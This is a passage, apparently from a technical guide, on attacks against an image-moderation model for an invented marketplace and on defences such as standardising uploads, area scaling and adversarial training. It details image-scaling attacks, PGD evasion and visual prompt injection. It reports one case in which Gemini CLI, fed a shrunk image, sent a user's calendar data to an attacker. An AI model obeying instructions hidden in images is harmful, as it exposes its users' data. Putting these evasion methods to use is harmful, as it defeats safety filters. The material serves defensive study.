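Xia and Chen report that tailored images also beat the two systems that blended the model's copy with a fixed background. If the model's copy is blended with black and the buyer's page is white, the attacker can set $a = 1-(E-M)$ and $I = M/a$. With the same targets as before, alpha is 0.4 and the stored brightness is 0.25, which gives 0.1 on black and 0.7 on white. Blending works as a defence only if buyers see the blended copy too.

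The marketplace can check for such a file by blending it once with black and once with white. The two results are identical for an opaque picture and differ by $1-a$ at every transparent pixel. Legitimate logos with cut-out backgrounds will also differ, so a difference is a reason to inspect the file but doesn't prove an attack. Xia and Chen propose a more elaborate detector that blends the image with 256 shades of grey and compares the brightness distribution of each result with that of the stored colours. It correctly classified all 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary ones in their test. However, the researchers made the attack images with their own method, and a small altered area in a colour photograph might change the overall distribution too little to trigger the detector.

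A pipeline that ignores an image's orientation tag wrongly assumes that the pixels are stored in the order they appear on screen. The tag has eight possible values, covering quarter turns and mirror images. A pipeline can also apply the tag twice, if one program turns the pixels upright but leaves the tag in the file for the next. Testing with eight copies of a photograph, one for each value, will reveal both errors.

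A red value of 200 can mean different reds in different files, because a file can contain a colour profile, which is a table or formula that maps its numbers to real colours. Browsers generally apply the profile, but in Pillow the programmer has to do it. A seller could, in principle, store a picture of a knife in the darkest 20 of the 256 brightness levels and add a profile that stretches them over the full range. Buyers would see the knife, but a model given the unconverted pixels would receive an almost black rectangle. A system can detect such files by checking for a large average difference between the pixels before and after colour conversion.

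A file can also contain more than one picture. Project Zero notes that the DNG format allows a preview alongside the main image. GIF, WebP and PNG files can be animated. The model usually receives one frame, which might show an umbrella, while the buyer's browser goes on to show a knife. In an animated PNG, the picture that older software displays may not be part of the animation at all. A system can detect extra pictures by counting the frames before decoding.

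Correct JPEG decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file, and these differences can move a photograph with a borderline score across the threshold. Damaged files produce larger differences. If a file breaks off halfway, some decoders reject it, while others fill the missing half with grey. The marketplace can decode a sample of uploads with a second decoder, compare the pixels, and investigate any picture whose values differ by more than a few steps out of 255.

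### Turning every upload into one standard picture

The marketplace can resolve all of these ambiguities by deciding once what picture a file contains and never using the seller's file again. The order of the steps matters because the early ones limit what the later ones have to handle.

1. Accept few formats. JPEG and PNG are enough for a marketplace, although some iPhone owners will have to convert their photographs. The software should identify the format from the file's first bytes, not its name, and refuse the file if the matching decoder fails. Trying another decoder is what exposed Samsung's phones.

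2. Read the dimensions and the number of frames before decoding. A limit of 50 million pixels allows for most phone cameras and keeps the decoded picture to 150 MB. The marketplace should refuse animations.

3. Decode in an isolated process with no network access, no passwords and no other sellers' files, and with a limit of perhaps 1 GB of memory and a few seconds. The checks in the first two steps belong in this process as well, since they also read hostile bytes. A fresh process for each upload prevents one malicious file from changing the next seller's picture. If starting a process takes 50 milliseconds, a million uploads need about 14 hours of processor time a day, which a single processor core can supply.

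4. Flatten transparency on a fixed background. White is sensible because most browsers show pictures on white, so honest sellers' listings will look as they expect.

5. Apply the orientation tag and the colour profile once, converting to sRGB, the usual colour standard for the web. Then delete both, so that no later program can apply them again.

6. Produce one standard pixel array, with a fixed channel order, three one-byte values per pixel and no metadata. The main server should check that the array has the expected size, because a hijacked decoder could return anything.

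7. Derive the reviewer's view, the buyer's view and the model input from this array. The marketplace makes a new JPEG from the array for the listing and keeps the original, if it needs evidence, where no program opens it automatically.

The last step provides most of the protection against ambiguous files. If an engineer makes a mistake in step 4 and the software discards alpha, the standard array will hold the umbrella instead of the knife. The model will pass the image, but buyers will also see an umbrella, so the seller gains nothing. Decoders may still render the new JPEG slightly differently, but it contains nothing the seller added to the file except the picture.

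These seven steps don't stop a well-formed image whose pixels are designed to mislead the model. A photograph with changes of 4/255, or with a printed sticker beside the knife, can pass through all of them with the attack intact. Image-scaling attacks also remain possible because the image the reviewer sees still differs in size from the one the model receives.

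## Resizing images so that the sender cannot choose what the model sees

The standard pixel array determines which picture an upload contains. The marketplace then shrinks that array from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 for the model. If the resizing method ignores most of the pixels, the seller has another way to show buyers one picture and the model a different one. This works with an ordinary file, and the seller needs to know only the resizing method and the model's input size, not its weights or training data.

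### How an image-scaling attack works

Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019). Common libraries reduce the width of a picture first and then its height, and every output value is a weighted sum of input values. For one colour channel, the whole operation is therefore two matrix multiplications:

$$D = L\,S\,R$$

Here $S$ is the full-size picture and $D$ is the reduced one. $L$, which has 224 rows and 2,240 columns, reduces the height, and $R$ reduces the width. The numbers in $L$ and $R$ depend only on the resizing method and the two sizes, so a seller can calculate them once and reuse them for every photograph.

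Suppose $S$ shows a flick knife and the seller wants the model to receive $T$, a small picture of an umbrella. The seller looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the knife photograph that makes it shrink to the umbrella:

$$\text{minimise } \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|L(S+\Delta)R - T\|_\infty \le \tau, \quad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. Standard software solves problems of this type, but five million unknowns are a lot to handle at once, so the attack works backwards through the resize. It first finds a picture 224 pixels wide and 2,240 high that turns into the umbrella when the software reduces its height. Then it finds a full-size picture that turns into this intermediate one when the software reduces its width. Each column or row is a separate small problem.

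### Why the resize ignores most of the picture

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why the attack succeeds. To produce one row of the output, the software moves along the input in steps and, at each stop, takes a weighted average of the pixels inside a small window, the kernel. The length of the step is the scaling ratio $\beta$, here 10 pixels. If the kernel's width $\sigma$ is smaller than the step, the pixels between one window and the next have no effect on the result. For a square picture, the share of pixels that the software uses is at most

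$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

When the marketplace shrinks an image tenfold along each side, nearest-neighbour resizing uses 1 pixel in 100, because its kernel is one pixel wide. Bilinear resizing, whose kernel is two pixels wide, uses at most 4 in 100. It uses fewer when the kernel is centred exactly on a pixel, because that pixel then gets all the weight.

Suppose a block of 10 by 10 pixels on the blade has a uniform brightness of 180, and the corresponding pixel in the resized image must be 60 to show the umbrella. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the seller darkens one pixel by 120, which lowers the block's average brightness by only 1.2. A buyer is unlikely to notice. With the bilinear kernel, the seller darkens four pixels and the average falls by 4.8. If the software instead averaged all 100 pixels, the seller would have to erase most of the blade, either by darkening every pixel by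 120 or by turning 66 of them black and darkening another by 120.

The seller also controls the ratio by choosing the picture's size. The marketplace accepts pictures of up to 50 million pixels, or about 7,071 pixels on each side for a square picture. At that size, nearest-neighbour resizing reads only about one pixel in 1,000.

Two libraries can give very different protection under the same method name. Pillow widens its kernel as the ratio grows, except for nearest-neighbour, so that the windows overlap and every pixel counts. This is called antialiased scaling. OpenCV and TensorFlow, in the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, kept the kernel fixed for every method in the table except area scaling, which averages all the pixels that an output pixel replaces. For a tenfold reduction, the widths are as follows:

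| Method | Kernel in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pixels read | Kernel in Pillow | Pixels read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | at most 4% | 20 | all |
| Bicubic | 4 | at most 16% | 40 | all |
| Area | 10 | all | 10 | all |

Moving a pipeline from Pillow to OpenCV can therefore open it to the attack, even if the setting stays "bilinear". Defaults and options also differ between versions, so testing the resizer is safer than relying on its documentation. An engineer can test it by changing one pixel at a time within a block and checking that the output changes every time.

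### Area scaling and repairing the pixels that matter

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19, an older classifier, with pictures from ImageNet. The classifier nearly always gave the reduced picture the class that the attacker wanted, even with Pillow, where the lowest success rate was 87%. The researchers also tested whether 36 volunteers could tell that something was wrong with the full-size picture. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the volunteers missed most attack images at ratios above 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods they always spotted the hidden picture.

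That second test is stricter than a knife seller needs, because it counts an attack as a failure if a volunteer notices the hidden picture at all. In the marketplace, only buyers look at a listing that the model has passed, and a buyer who sees a knife with a faint umbrella across it may still order the knife. Antialiased scaling makes the attack easier to notice, so it helps most where a person checks each picture.

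An attacker who knows about Pillow's wider kernel can try to limit the visible damage by concentrating the changes in a few pixels. When Quiring and colleagues tried this, the attack worked on none of 120 image pairs for bilinear scaling and on one of 120 for bicubic, where it left obvious traces.

Testing area scaling required two new attacks, because the original one does not apply to it. One attack spread small changes over each block, and the other pushed as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both produced the class the attacker wanted every time, but they largely overwrote the original picture. The second attack typically changed about half the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Quiring and colleagues then let the attacker choose the original that was most similar to the target. The altered pictures matched their originals more closely, and for one of the two attacks the average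 similarity rose slightly above the minimum the researchers had set for a successful attack. They still judged the hidden picture visible in every case, so the conclusion for this harder test depends more on their inspection than on the measurement.

The paper's other defence repairs the picture before a vulnerable resize. The defender knows which pixels the resize will read, so the software can replace each one with the median of a window of surrounding pixels, excluding any others that the resize will read. An attacker then has to change about half of the window to control the median. No existing attack image still worked after this repair, and the classifier returned to its original answer for at least 99.6% of them. It also kept its answer for about 99% of unaltered pictures. Attackers who knew about the repair had to change around 40% of the pixels in each window before it began to fail,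 and the changes were already plainly visible at 20%.

Repairing an image with the median filter takes far less time than running VGG19. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead of computing the median, recovered the original answer for only 88% to 98% of attack images. The median filter makes sense for a company that cannot change its resizing method, for instance because it would have to retrain its model. The marketplace can switch to area scaling, though that alone can leave noise from a failed attack in the model's input, which sometimes changes the answer.

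### Attacking the resize and the model together

The leftover noise matters because a seller needs only a small change that lowers the score for "prohibited", not a whole hidden umbrella. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz used this in the attack they described in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022). The attack uses only the system's decisions, and it treats the resize, the scaling defence and the model as one system when searching for a harmful change. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it. The researchers also found that ordinary decision-based attacks perform much better when they exploit a vulnerable resize, and they demonstrated the problem on a commercial image analysis service.

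A change of 4/255 to every value of the model input has an L2 norm of about 6.1. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the seller can produce it by changing one pixel in 100, and the L2 norm of the change to the full photograph is also 6.1. With area scaling, the smallest change that has the same effect is 4/255 to all 100 pixels of every block, which raises the norm tenfold, to about 61. However, most buyers would not care about such a small change to each pixel.

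The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Area scaling makes it hard to plant a different picture unnoticed, as Quiring and colleagues claimed, but it does not protect a model that small changes can mislead. A team that tests its resizing and its model separately could miss this weakness.

A system can also try to detect scaling attacks instead of neutralising them. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares detectors for this purpose. It reports reliable detection of attacks that replace the entire reduced picture, even when the attacker knew the detector, and strong detection of attacks that replace only a small part. The marketplace could run a simple check of this kind by reducing each photograph twice, once with nearest-neighbour and once with area scaling, and comparing the results. Fabric and hair will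 cause some differences, but a different object is very unlikely to appear by accident. A marketplace that already uses area scaling gains little direct protection from the check, but it can learn which accounts are attempting attacks.

### Demonstrations on production systems

Many vision-language models accept pictures of varying sizes, but the software around the model often shrinks large pictures, which can make scaling attacks possible. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a security company's account of its own tests, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the software has shrunk them. The model may then follow these instructions as if its operator had written them, which is called prompt injection.

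In the most serious demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, which then sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. This depended on a default setting in a connected tool that approved every action without asking the user. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on a phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, so they could not see the text. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its tests don't establish how reliable the attack was.

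Its free tool, Anamorpher, builds such pictures for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. For bicubic resizing, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and brightens the pixels there that the resizing weights most heavily. In the reduced version, the background turns red while the letters stay black.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. Where shrinking is unavoidable, users should see a preview of what the model receives, and text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Trail of Bits considers the search for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm a poor basis for security. Quiring and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm made a large difference to hidden pictures, but they tested only one family of attacks. Later work on text hidden in coarse patterns supports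 Trail of Bits' more cautious view.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried to strengthen the attack with feedback. Their program altered 20 photographs step by step and used the answers of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which changes to keep. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. The evidence is weak. The abstract instead gives a success rate of 84.5% and compares it with a 32.1% baseline for which the paper has no table. Success rates also ranged only from 86% to 92% across resizing methods, although an attack that relies on particular pixels should depend heavily on the method. The typical change, about 18 to 22 brightness levels, might have misled the model even without resizing.

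### Finding out the resizing settings

Keeping an operator's settings secret may not prevent these attacks, because attackers can work out the settings by testing the system. Trail of Bits identified the resizing methods by submitting checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered other settings by asking models to count.

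Most vision-language models cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Hu and colleagues gave models six-by-six grids of coloured cells and asked how many cells were on each side. When the borders between cells fall exactly on the borders between patches, every patch contains a single colour and no edge, and the model often miscounts. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped whenever the cell size was a multiple of 14 pixels, which suggested a patch size of 14 pixels.

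GPT-4o showed no such pattern, which suggested that the system first resized every picture to one fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is $C$ pixels wide, the fixed size is $F$ and the patch size is $P$, accuracy should drop at multiples of

$$t = \frac{P\,C}{F}$$

On a canvas of 448 pixels, it dropped at multiples of 14, so $F$ had to be 32 times $P$. Four common combinations of $F$ and $P$ fit that ratio. To choose between them, the researchers resized test pictures to each candidate size in advance and checked which version most often got the same answer as the untouched picture. A size of 512 matched most often by a clear margin, which gives a patch size of 16.

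The full procedure took about 48,000 queries, but a smaller run costing $10 to $50 is enough to show the pattern. Knowing the settings helped attackers modestly, raising the success rate of attacks with changes of up to 8/255 from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. Both are older models. The method also does not reveal which resizing algorithm a system uses.

The marketplace's classifier doesn't count anything, but the seller has an easier way to find its resizing settings. There are only a few common resizing methods and input sizes. For each combination, the seller can prepare a harmless picture that shows a knife only when resized with that combination, upload it, and see whether the marketplace holds it back for review. Testing five methods and six sizes takes at most 30 uploads, and each account allows 50, so the marketplace should assume that sellers know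 its settings.

### Text that appears at small sizes under any method

Shrinking an image can change its meaning even if the resize uses every pixel. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make finely textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, with a written instruction hidden in the coarse pattern of light and dark. At full size, the texture distracts from the letters, but shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters.

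Proper averaging reveals the text in this attack, whereas it dilutes the isolated pixels in which the attack by Xiao and colleagues hides its content.

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the picture was shrunk. Across 300 pictures and four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Some of the text may have been legible to a careful viewer at full size, because the test did not check whether people noticed it. Models acted on the text much less often than they read it. In a test, two web agents (models that operate web pages) took a harmful action about 4% of the time, compared with about 2% for the baseline pictures.

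The marketplace can't rely on the 6.85% figure just because its model's input is 224 pixels wide. All of the test pictures started at 512 pixels, so the reduction ratio and the final size changed together, and the experiment can't show which matters more. Going from 2,240 pixels to 224 is a steeper reduction than going from 512 to 64.

Ordinary defences had almost no effect in a separate test with 100 pictures. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time with area scaling, a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking.

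Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, a detector that has a model transcribe the text in ten versions of each picture. One is the 512-pixel version, and the other nine combine three smaller sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text that is missing from the 512-pixel version appears consistently in the smaller ones. On 70 new attack pictures, it lowered the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

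The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector. They retrained the image generator on eight pictures that had got past ScaleGuard and tested the result on 40 new attack pictures. ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40%. But only 15.0% succeeded with the defence in place, because the retrained attack was weaker overall and worked just 42.5% of the time even without the defence. The researchers tried only one short round of adaptation, so a persistent attacker might well do better.

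The size of the effect also depends on how strictly one judges whether a model has reported the text. Under a stricter rule, the first result becomes a fall from 15.7% to 5.7%. The second becomes a fall from 17.5% to 7.5%, which could be due to chance. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, but with so few pictures the true false alarm rate could still be about 4%, or 40,000 a day for a system that receives a million photographs daily.

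### Different pictures with exactly the same model input

In all the attacks so far, the sender tries to control what the model receives. A sender can also leave the model's input unchanged and alter only what people see. Cakiroglu and colleagues show how to do this precisely, using pairs of images that become bit-identical after resizing.

A resize from 2,240 to 224 values per row has fewer outputs than inputs, so there are always patterns of changes to the input that leave the output unchanged. These patterns form the null space of the resize. For example, if the software halves the width by averaging pairs of pixels, raising one pixel of a pair by 60 and lowering the other by 60 leaves the average unchanged.

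Wider kernels need more elaborate patterns. When antialiased bilinear scaling halves a picture, it weights four neighbouring pixels in the proportions 1, 3, 3, 1, and each window overlaps the next by two pixels. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1. In the window that covers the whole pattern, the weighted changes are

$$1\cdot 1 + 3\cdot(-3) + 3\cdot 3 + 1\cdot(-1) = 0$$

The window to the left covers only the first two changes and gives $3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-3) = 0$. The window to the right covers only the last two and gives $1\cdot 3 + 3\cdot(-1) = 0$. The pattern therefore vanishes. Multiplied by 20, it changes pixels by up to 60 brightness levels, which is enough to draw visible marks. One picture in a pair might contain two such marks and the other three, so the correct answer to "How many marks are there?" would differ between them.

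All 45 pairs built for three vision-language models were identical after preprocessing. None of the 147 control attempts produced an identical pair, including those with patterns that only nearly cancelled. For the 18 pairs where the models' scores could be compared, the difference was exactly zero.

Patterns that cancel when a picture is reduced always exist, but they fit into a picture only if they consist of whole numbers no larger than 255. The construction met this requirement in the 17 configurations with whole-number reduction ratios (2, 3, 4 or 6) but not in the three with ratios of 1.5 and 2.5. At 1.5, the smallest pattern for bicubic scaling would need changes in the billions. The proof for these three configurations rules out only this type of construction, and rounding could still make two different pictures match by chance.

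A better filter does not help much at large ratios. All four filters that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined allowed the construction at ratios of 6 and 8. The filter that corresponds to area scaling was the easiest to exploit, even though area scaling is the best defence against planted pictures, because changes that add up to zero within a block disappear from the output. When the marketplace shrinks an image tenfold in each dimension, each output pixel depends only on the average of 100 input pixels, so 99 of every 100 independent ways to change the block have no effect.

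Area scaling limits what the sender can hide, though. The pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing ignores can hold a complete photograph of a knife, but with area scaling the hidden part must cancel out when averaged over every small block, so it consists of fine stripes and dots. A buyer would see the knife only when looking closely, and a thumbnail would show the umbrella. It is probably more practical to hide small text, such as a phone number or the words "ask for the other item".

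Natural photographs also leave little room for the marks. Of 200 that the researchers resized to a suitable size, 48 could carry the marks at a multiplier of 20, and only 8 kept them clearly legible. Compressing a picture as a JPEG after it is constructed usually breaks the exact match. The marketplace could therefore remove exact matches by compressing each picture again before the resize, but the two model inputs would probably still be almost the same, so a classifier would have little to distinguish them by.

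Better training cannot separate an exact pair, whose two images are identical after resizing. Neither can any other defence applied after the resize, such as a filter that inspects the model input or a second model that checks the first. Their accuracy over the pair is 50%. Even a certificate, a mathematical proof that small changes cannot alter a prediction, would apply equally to the correct answer and the wrong one. The system has to process the original pixels again, for instance by examining enlarged sections, or stop showing people details that the model never received.

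### Choosing a defence

The marketplace cannot ask sellers for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but it can bring what the model receives closer to what buyers see. It could use area scaling to reduce every photograph to 1,120 by 1,120 pixels and publish only that version. It could then split the published picture into 25 sections of 224 by 224 pixels and give these to the model without further reduction, along with a reduced view of the whole picture for objects that span several sections.

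If the model needs 5 milliseconds per input, processing 26 inputs for each of a million photographs a day takes about 36 hours, which two processors can handle. The greater burden may be on reviewers, because every extra input is another chance of a false alarm. A marketplace that cannot take on this work should at least use area scaling, which requires almost no extra processing.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost and evidence |
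|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse oversized images, so that no reduction is necessary | Planted pictures, text that appears only after shrinking, exact matches | Small pixel changes that mislead the model | Practical only if the model accepts large inputs; Trail of Bits recommends it, and the protection follows from how the attacks work |
| Use area or antialiased scaling | Planted pictures that people would not notice | Visible double images, text in coarse patterns, exact matches, small pixel changes | Very cheap; Quiring and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew the method |
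| Show people the reduced image | Any difference between people's picture and the model's that comes from resizing | Small pixel changes, and content that people overlook | Buyers and reviewers lose detail; the protection follows from the design but fails if anyone can still open the original |
| Compare several scales | Many planted pictures and some text in coarse patterns | Details lost at every scale compared, and attackers who adapt repeatedly | Up to ten model runs per image; Zhao and colleagues tested it on small samples with one round of adaptation |

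## Making the model harder to mislead by small pixel changes

Area scaling stops a seller from hiding an umbrella in the knife photograph. The seller can still change every pixel slightly, in a pattern calculated to lower the score for "prohibited". The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on pictures that an attack has altered. This makes the model harder to mislead with the kind of change used in training. But it makes the model less accurate on ordinary photographs, and the marketplace receives about 10,000 of those for every manipulated one.

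### How invisible changes add up

In the simplest possible model, the gap between the logits for "prohibited" and "permitted" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, plus a constant:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. A seller who knows them lowers every value that has a positive weight by 4/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the gap a little, and together they lower it by

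$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

The pixel changes lower a photograph's gap from 2 to about −0.4 and its score from 0.88 to 0.41, so the listing goes live. Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically shifts the gap by about 0.006, roughly 400 times less than these changes do.

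Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise the number of inputs. Each added value increases the shift in the score, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at 4/255. With weights of the same size, the score for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, would shift by just 0.05. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the number of inputs, since a model with fewer inputs usually needs larger weights to produce the same scores.

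### Projected gradient descent

Deep networks are only roughly linear near any given picture, so the most harmful direction changes as the picture changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), works like this:

1. Choose a budget and add a random change that stays within it.
2. Run the altered picture through the model and compute the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct label.
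3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of raising each input value slightly. One backward pass through the network does this for all 150,528 values at once.
4. Move every value up or down by a fixed step, whichever raises the loss.
5. Pull back any value that has moved further than the budget allows or has left the valid range.
6. Repeat from step 2.

For a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, steps 2 to 5 are

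$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\right)\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the change so far, $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the size of a step and "proj" is the pulling back. Suppose one value starts at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is four and each step is one. The random start puts it at 122, and three times in a row the gradient calls for an increase. The value goes to 123, then to 124, and then stays at 124 because 125 would exceed the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

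NVIDIA's attack on the traffic-light picture used the same method. The engineers defined the loss as the difference between PaliGemma 2's logits for "stop" and "go". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The engineers don't state a budget, so the example shows how quickly PGD works but not how small a change would have been enough.

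The seller also has to put the calculated change into a photograph. With area scaling, that means changing all 100 pixels of a block by the same amount. If the seller saves the result as a PNG, which is lossless, the change reaches the model intact.

### Attacking without the weights

A seller who doesn't have the marketplace's weights can run PGD on a substitute, another model trained for a similar task, and hope that the altered photograph also misleads the marketplace's model. The obvious substitute is the public model that the marketplace started from. The seller can run PGD entirely at home and upload only the altered photographs.

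Even a low success rate may be enough. When Szegedy and his co-authors tried altered digits on other networks, the lowest success rate was 2%. If each upload had a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, a seller with 50 uploads would succeed at least once 64% of the time. The attempts would not be independent, because photographs made with one substitute tend to fail for the same reason, but the seller can switch substitutes.

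The attacker can instead query the marketplace's own model. If the service returns scores, the attacker can submit the picture twice, once with a faint random pattern added and once with the same pattern subtracted, and compare the two scores. Averaging the differences over many patterns gives a rough gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD in place of the exact one. If the service returns only decisions, the attacker can start from an accepted picture and move it towards the knife photograph in small steps, keeping only the steps the service accepts.

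Both query methods can take hundreds or thousands of attempts. At the marketplace's invented prices, 1,000 attempts would require 20 accounts, costing $400 in total, and about 33 hours of uploading. A seller would lose money doing this for one knife with a profit of $40, but might come out ahead by reusing the photograph for a hundred identical knives. Upload limits do much less against attacks that use substitute models, so the model has to become harder to mislead.

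### Why such pictures exist

The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why a trained model has weights that let this happen. Researchers disagree about the reason, which matters to a defender because a second model trained separately should not share errors that are accidents of one training run, whereas every model trained on similar data will have the errors that come from the data.

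*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. It proposes that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label, although people do not notice them and a small change can reverse them. An ordinary model learns these "non-robust features" because they improve its accuracy. The main experiment changed every training picture slightly towards another class and relabelled it as that class. The changes were invisible, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new model trained only on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. If the changes had been meaningless flaws of one network, a new network could not have learned anything useful about real cats from them.

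In a second experiment, researchers removed from the training pictures everything that an adversarially trained model did not use. Ordinary training on the remaining content produced a fairly robust model, which also suggests that the weakness comes from the pictures rather than the training method.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition helps explain why small pixel changes can mislead a network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, which is possible if few features are active at once. The features overlap, so each one leaks slightly into the others. Suppose 60 unrelated features each leak 5% into the feature for "knife". An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.1 in the harmful direction shifts the knife feature by 0.3. In normal pictures, the leaks are small and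 mostly cancel.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes the network easier to mislead. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, those that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, except when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether robustness goes with less superposition, and only indirectly. They trained small networks to reconstruct ResNet18's internal values from a few active features, and this worked better for more robust versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

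The mislabelled pictures can't be used to choose between these two accounts, because Gorton and Lewis also expect the changes to carry bits of useful features. The accounts may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses an artificial dataset in which the researchers chose in advance which features were robust. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer to pack. On this reading, the reduced superposition in ResNet18 could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

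Each account may explain only some cases. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Such bugs would probably transfer poorly to other models, so a seller with a substitute model would gain little from them.

Models may also be easy to mislead because they accept too wide a range of images as, for example, a knife. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set people would assign to it. Because the network's set extends in so many directions, a small change to almost any photograph can move it into the wrong class. The researchers found this mismatch in several kinds of network, but their argument that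 it causes the fragility rests on a simplified mathematical model.

The 2019 experiments remain the strongest evidence because they tested how changing the training data affected new models. They also suggest that a more robust model will be less accurate on honest sellers' photographs, because it stops using non-robust features that helped it with them.

### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

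$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled photographs. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. For each batch of photographs, the software runs PGD against the current model, then updates the weights in the usual way, using the attacked photographs with their correct labels. Training on a fixed set of altered knife photographs would be much less useful, because the model could learn those particular patterns while remaining vulnerable to others.

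PGD finds a harmful pixel change but not necessarily the worst one, so training on pictures altered this way doesn't guarantee robustness without a certificate. Many teams also use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for giving different answers to the unaltered and altered versions. Raising the penalty's weight makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

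The limit on pixel changes during training should come from the threat model, but a larger limit is not always better. If the attack can change a picture so much that a person would no longer recognise the object, the model is trained to give a wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs of this in training on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The marketplace could train models at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and compare how much accuracy each one loses on unaltered images.

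In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with training on random noise, using 229 models trained on seven datasets. In most cases adversarial training improved resistance to random changes as well as to attacks. Methods designed for random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered images but were less resistant to attacks. They may be the better choice for a production-line camera that has to cope with dust on the lens but not with attackers, whereas the marketplace needs resistance to attacks.

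### What the training costs to run

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so a 20-hour training run would take 180 hours. The finished model runs as fast as one trained normally.

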